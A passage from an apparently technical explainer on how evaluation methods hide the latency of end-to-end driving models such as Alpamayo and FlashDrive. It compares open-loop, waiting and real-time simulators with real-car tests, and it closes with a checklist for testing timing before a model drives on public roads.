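Alpamayo 1 is the newer name for Alpamayo-R1, and both timings come from the same type of card, so the processor doesn't explain the sevenfold gap. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain it either. NVIDIA's timing included 40 reasoning tokens, while the decoding time and speed that Li and colleagues report imply about 15, which took about four times as long to generate.

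The most likely explanation is the size of the model, because NVIDIA's version produced tokens too quickly to be a large one. The card can read at most 1.6 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, in the 1.75 milliseconds that each token took. *Alpamayo-R1* reports experiments on versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and only the smallest fits within that limit. The 3-billion version would fit at 8 bits, but only if the software wasted almost no time. NVIDIA therefore probably measured the 99 milliseconds on the 0.5-billion version, although it gives neither the size nor the number of bits for this timing. This version probably also used fewer cameras and took fewer flow-matching steps than the one Li and colleagues timed.

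The size matters because larger versions drove more accurately. In one of NVIDIA's comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter version had an 11 per cent lower path error than a 0.5-billion one. Someone who expects the larger model's accuracy in 99 milliseconds is probably combining the results of two different models.

The 99 milliseconds also exclude some of the delay between camera and controls. Encoding, prefill, reasoning and path generation alone add up to 98.7 milliseconds, so the figure doesn't include capturing and preparing the images or sending the path to the controls. NVIDIA drove a test car with the model through city traffic without human intervention. But the timing comes from a benchmark on the workstation card, and NVIDIA doesn't say in its account of the road tests whether the car used the same card.

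The figure for Alpamayo 2 Edge is higher than 99 milliseconds but is better evidence that a model can run in a car. It is for a chip that NVIDIA sells for cars, which has less than a sixth of the workstation card's memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA says the figure covers the time from camera image to path. The figure is still slightly more than the 0.14 seconds in the 50 km/h example, and an engineer would also need to know how long the slowest frames take when the rest of the driving software is running.

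### Why recorded driving hides delay

An open-loop test compares the model's path with the one a human drove in recorded driving. The software waits for the model to finish, so a model that takes five seconds gets the same score as one that takes 50 milliseconds if their paths are the same. Such a test measures FlashDrive's slightly higher path error but not the time it saves, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 8 metres.

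*Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed streaming evaluation for object detectors, which compares the true positions of objects at every moment of a recording with the latest output the detector has finished by then. If a detector takes 0.3 seconds to process a frame, a car crossing at 50 km/h will be at least 4 metres ahead of its reported position, and the test counts this gap as an error. A detector can reduce the error by predicting where the car will be when its output is ready.

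Streaming evaluation still uses a recording, which doesn't change in response to what the model does. On the road, a small planning error puts the car in a slightly different place, so the next images are different and errors can build up. Huang, Wan and colleagues tested LTF, a small driving network, which completed all five trips on their test route. After they trained it further on local recordings, its open-loop error fell, but the car drifted out of its lane on both of its next trips.

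### Simulators that wait for the model

In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect what happens next. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators still hide latency because they wait for the model's command before advancing the simulated world by each step. If the model takes two seconds to respond, a simulated pedestrian does not move during that time.

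Huang and colleagues removed this advantage in the CARLA simulator. They gave SimLingo half a second per plan, which is less than it needs, and kept applying its last command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo collided on 80 to 90 per cent of the routes. It had no collisions in another of their tests, which had no deadline.

### Simulators that keep the traffic moving

The simplest way to include latency is to delay every command by a fixed time. The delay test in *SWIFT* used 220 simulated routes, with three runs for each delay. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. The car successfully completed 52 per cent of routes at the shortest delay and 1 per cent at the longest. The model made its next decision only after the previous command took effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions. The results don't separate the harm of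 acting on old information from the harm of deciding too rarely.

A more exact method uses the time the model actually takes. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), the software times each run of the model and then moves CARLA forward by the corresponding number of steps. With 0.05-second steps, rounding up, a 717-millisecond answer would move the simulation forward 15 steps, and a 151-millisecond answer would move it forward 4.

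*Roboclock* (2026) describes a similar method for robots. The simulator saves the state of the world and pauses while the model computes. It then restores that state and runs forward under the old commands for as long as the model took, plus a fixed delay for the control system. This time excludes the simulator's own computation.

Without this separation, the simulated delay depends on how fast the simulator runs. In *Patronus* (2026), a 4-bit version of Alpamayo 1.5 shared one consumer graphics card with CARLA, and a typical model call took 10.9 seconds. The simulation ran at about half of real speed, so only about 5 seconds passed in the simulated world.

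Engineers should also time the model on the car's own computer, from sensor to steering and brakes, and reproduce those times in the simulator, including how much they vary. If they use latency measured in a data centre, the simulation shows how the model would drive a car with a data-centre chip.

The simulated car should also behave as the real one would while it waits for the model. Huang and colleagues froze SimLingo's camera images in bursts of up to three seconds while the model continued to receive the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their normal rate, but the car had crashed on most routes when it repeated old commands. Following a planned path is safer than repeating a steering command because the car can use its current position to correct its steering instead of continuing to turn.

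This may partly explain why the driving networks in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* failed with a delay of only 200 milliseconds. The simulator kept applying the previous command throughout the delay. Those results come from only six drives per town for each setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### FlashDrive's closed-loop results

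FlashDrive collided less often in simulated drives covering 100 randomly chosen clips in AlpaSim, with one path per plan. The table lists the rates given earlier and three other measures.

| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | With FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a collision | 19% | 15% |
| Clips in which the car left the road | 41% | 32% |
| Clips in which the car faced the wrong way for its lane | 45% | 51% |
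| Greatest distance from the recorded path | 20.0 m | 22.4 m |
| Progress relative to the recorded drive | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Computing time per simulation step | 1,150 ms | 463 ms |

Any of the first three differences could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and their drives were independent, a gap of at least nine points in the off-road rate would appear in about one comparison in five, and a gap of at least four points in the collision rate would appear in nearly half. The results give no sign that FlashDrive's shortcuts made the model drive much worse, but they don't show that it drives more safely.

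Li and colleagues don't say whether the simulated traffic kept moving while the model computed. The computing time in the table covers both rendering the images and running the model, and they present the reduction as a way to run more simulations, not as a cause of better driving. According to NVIDIA, AlpaSim runs the driving model, the renderer and the traffic as separate services, and developers can handle a slow model by adding more processes. Extra processes run more simulated drives at once but don't shorten the delay within each drive. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the simulation pauses while the model computes.

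If the simulator waited for each model to finish computing, the test compared only the quality of the paths, and FlashDrive's advantage on the road could be larger than the table suggests. If the traffic kept moving, the original model was driving with a delay of at least 0.7 seconds. Some of FlashDrive's apparent improvement could then come from its speed, which could hide any harm the shortcuts did to the quality of its paths.

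Li and colleagues could separate the two effects by running both versions first without delay and then with the delays they measured on Thor, 3.77 and 0.94 seconds. The same uncertainty affects KE:SAI's finding that its small network drove better than Alpamayo in AlpaSim. If the simulator waited for each model to respond, the comparison left out the small network's greatest advantage, its speed.

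### Driving tests in real cars

Huang and colleagues tested five models in a real car, which keeps moving while the model computes. Each model drove a 143-metre route with one right turn, at up to 14 km/h and with a safety driver ready to take over. The three models that met the 1.2-second deadline completed 14 of their 15 trips. The two that missed it, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, completed none of their ten. But ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, so latency was probably not its only problem.

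The researchers tested delay separately by holding back LTF's plans. The car still completed all three trips with an extra delay of one second, when its plan was typically 2.3 seconds old. With an extra two seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The limit on this route was therefore between one and two seconds of added delay, far longer than the delays that caused crashes in simulation, partly because the car was moving slowly and partly because it followed a path instead of repeating commands. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 14 metres during one second of added delay, and a pedestrian could step out in front of it in that time.

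*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose models not adapted for driving. Each model used a small set of tools to receive images from a Toyota Corolla and set the car's steering and speed on a 127-metre course marked with cones in a car park. The car kept following the last command while the model worked out the next one, and braked when the command expired, after 5 to 60 seconds.

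The median time from one tool call to the next driving command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds, depending on the model. At its top speed of 3.5 metres per second, the car would travel 17 metres in 4.9 seconds and 78 metres in 22.2 seconds. These times include mobile network delay, because the laptop running the agent software was online through a phone.

Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course. It took two attempts, and the successful run lasted 4 minutes and 44 seconds, at an average of about 1.6 km/h. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the first corner. Some failures came from acting on old images and others from misjudging which side of the cones the lane was on, so faster answers alone would not have prevented them all. The successful run depended on the car moving at less than walking pace on a course without traffic.

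### A checklist for accepting a model

Before a model drives on public roads, engineers can work through these steps:

1. Calculate the deadline for the hardest scene the car is meant to handle, from its speed, how far ahead it can detect an obstacle, and its braking.
2. Fix the exact version that will go into the car, including the number of bits, cameras, reasoning tokens and candidate paths. Measure accuracy and latency on that version.
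3. Time it on the car's own computer, from the camera image to the command that reaches the brakes, with all the other driving software running and the computer at its normal operating temperature.
4. Compare the deadline with the slowest frames, and count how many late frames occur in a row.
5. Run closed-loop simulations in which traffic keeps moving for as long as the model took in the car. Run them again without delay to find out how much of the harm comes from latency.
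6. Include scenes in which a hazard appears suddenly, and use enough of them that a difference of a few percentage points is unlikely to be chance.
7. Stop the model in the middle of a drive and check that the car follows its stored plan and comes to a safe stop.
8. Drive on a closed course with a safety driver, and raise the speed in stages up to the highest the car will use.
9. Repeat the timing and driving tests after every change to the model, the software or the chip.
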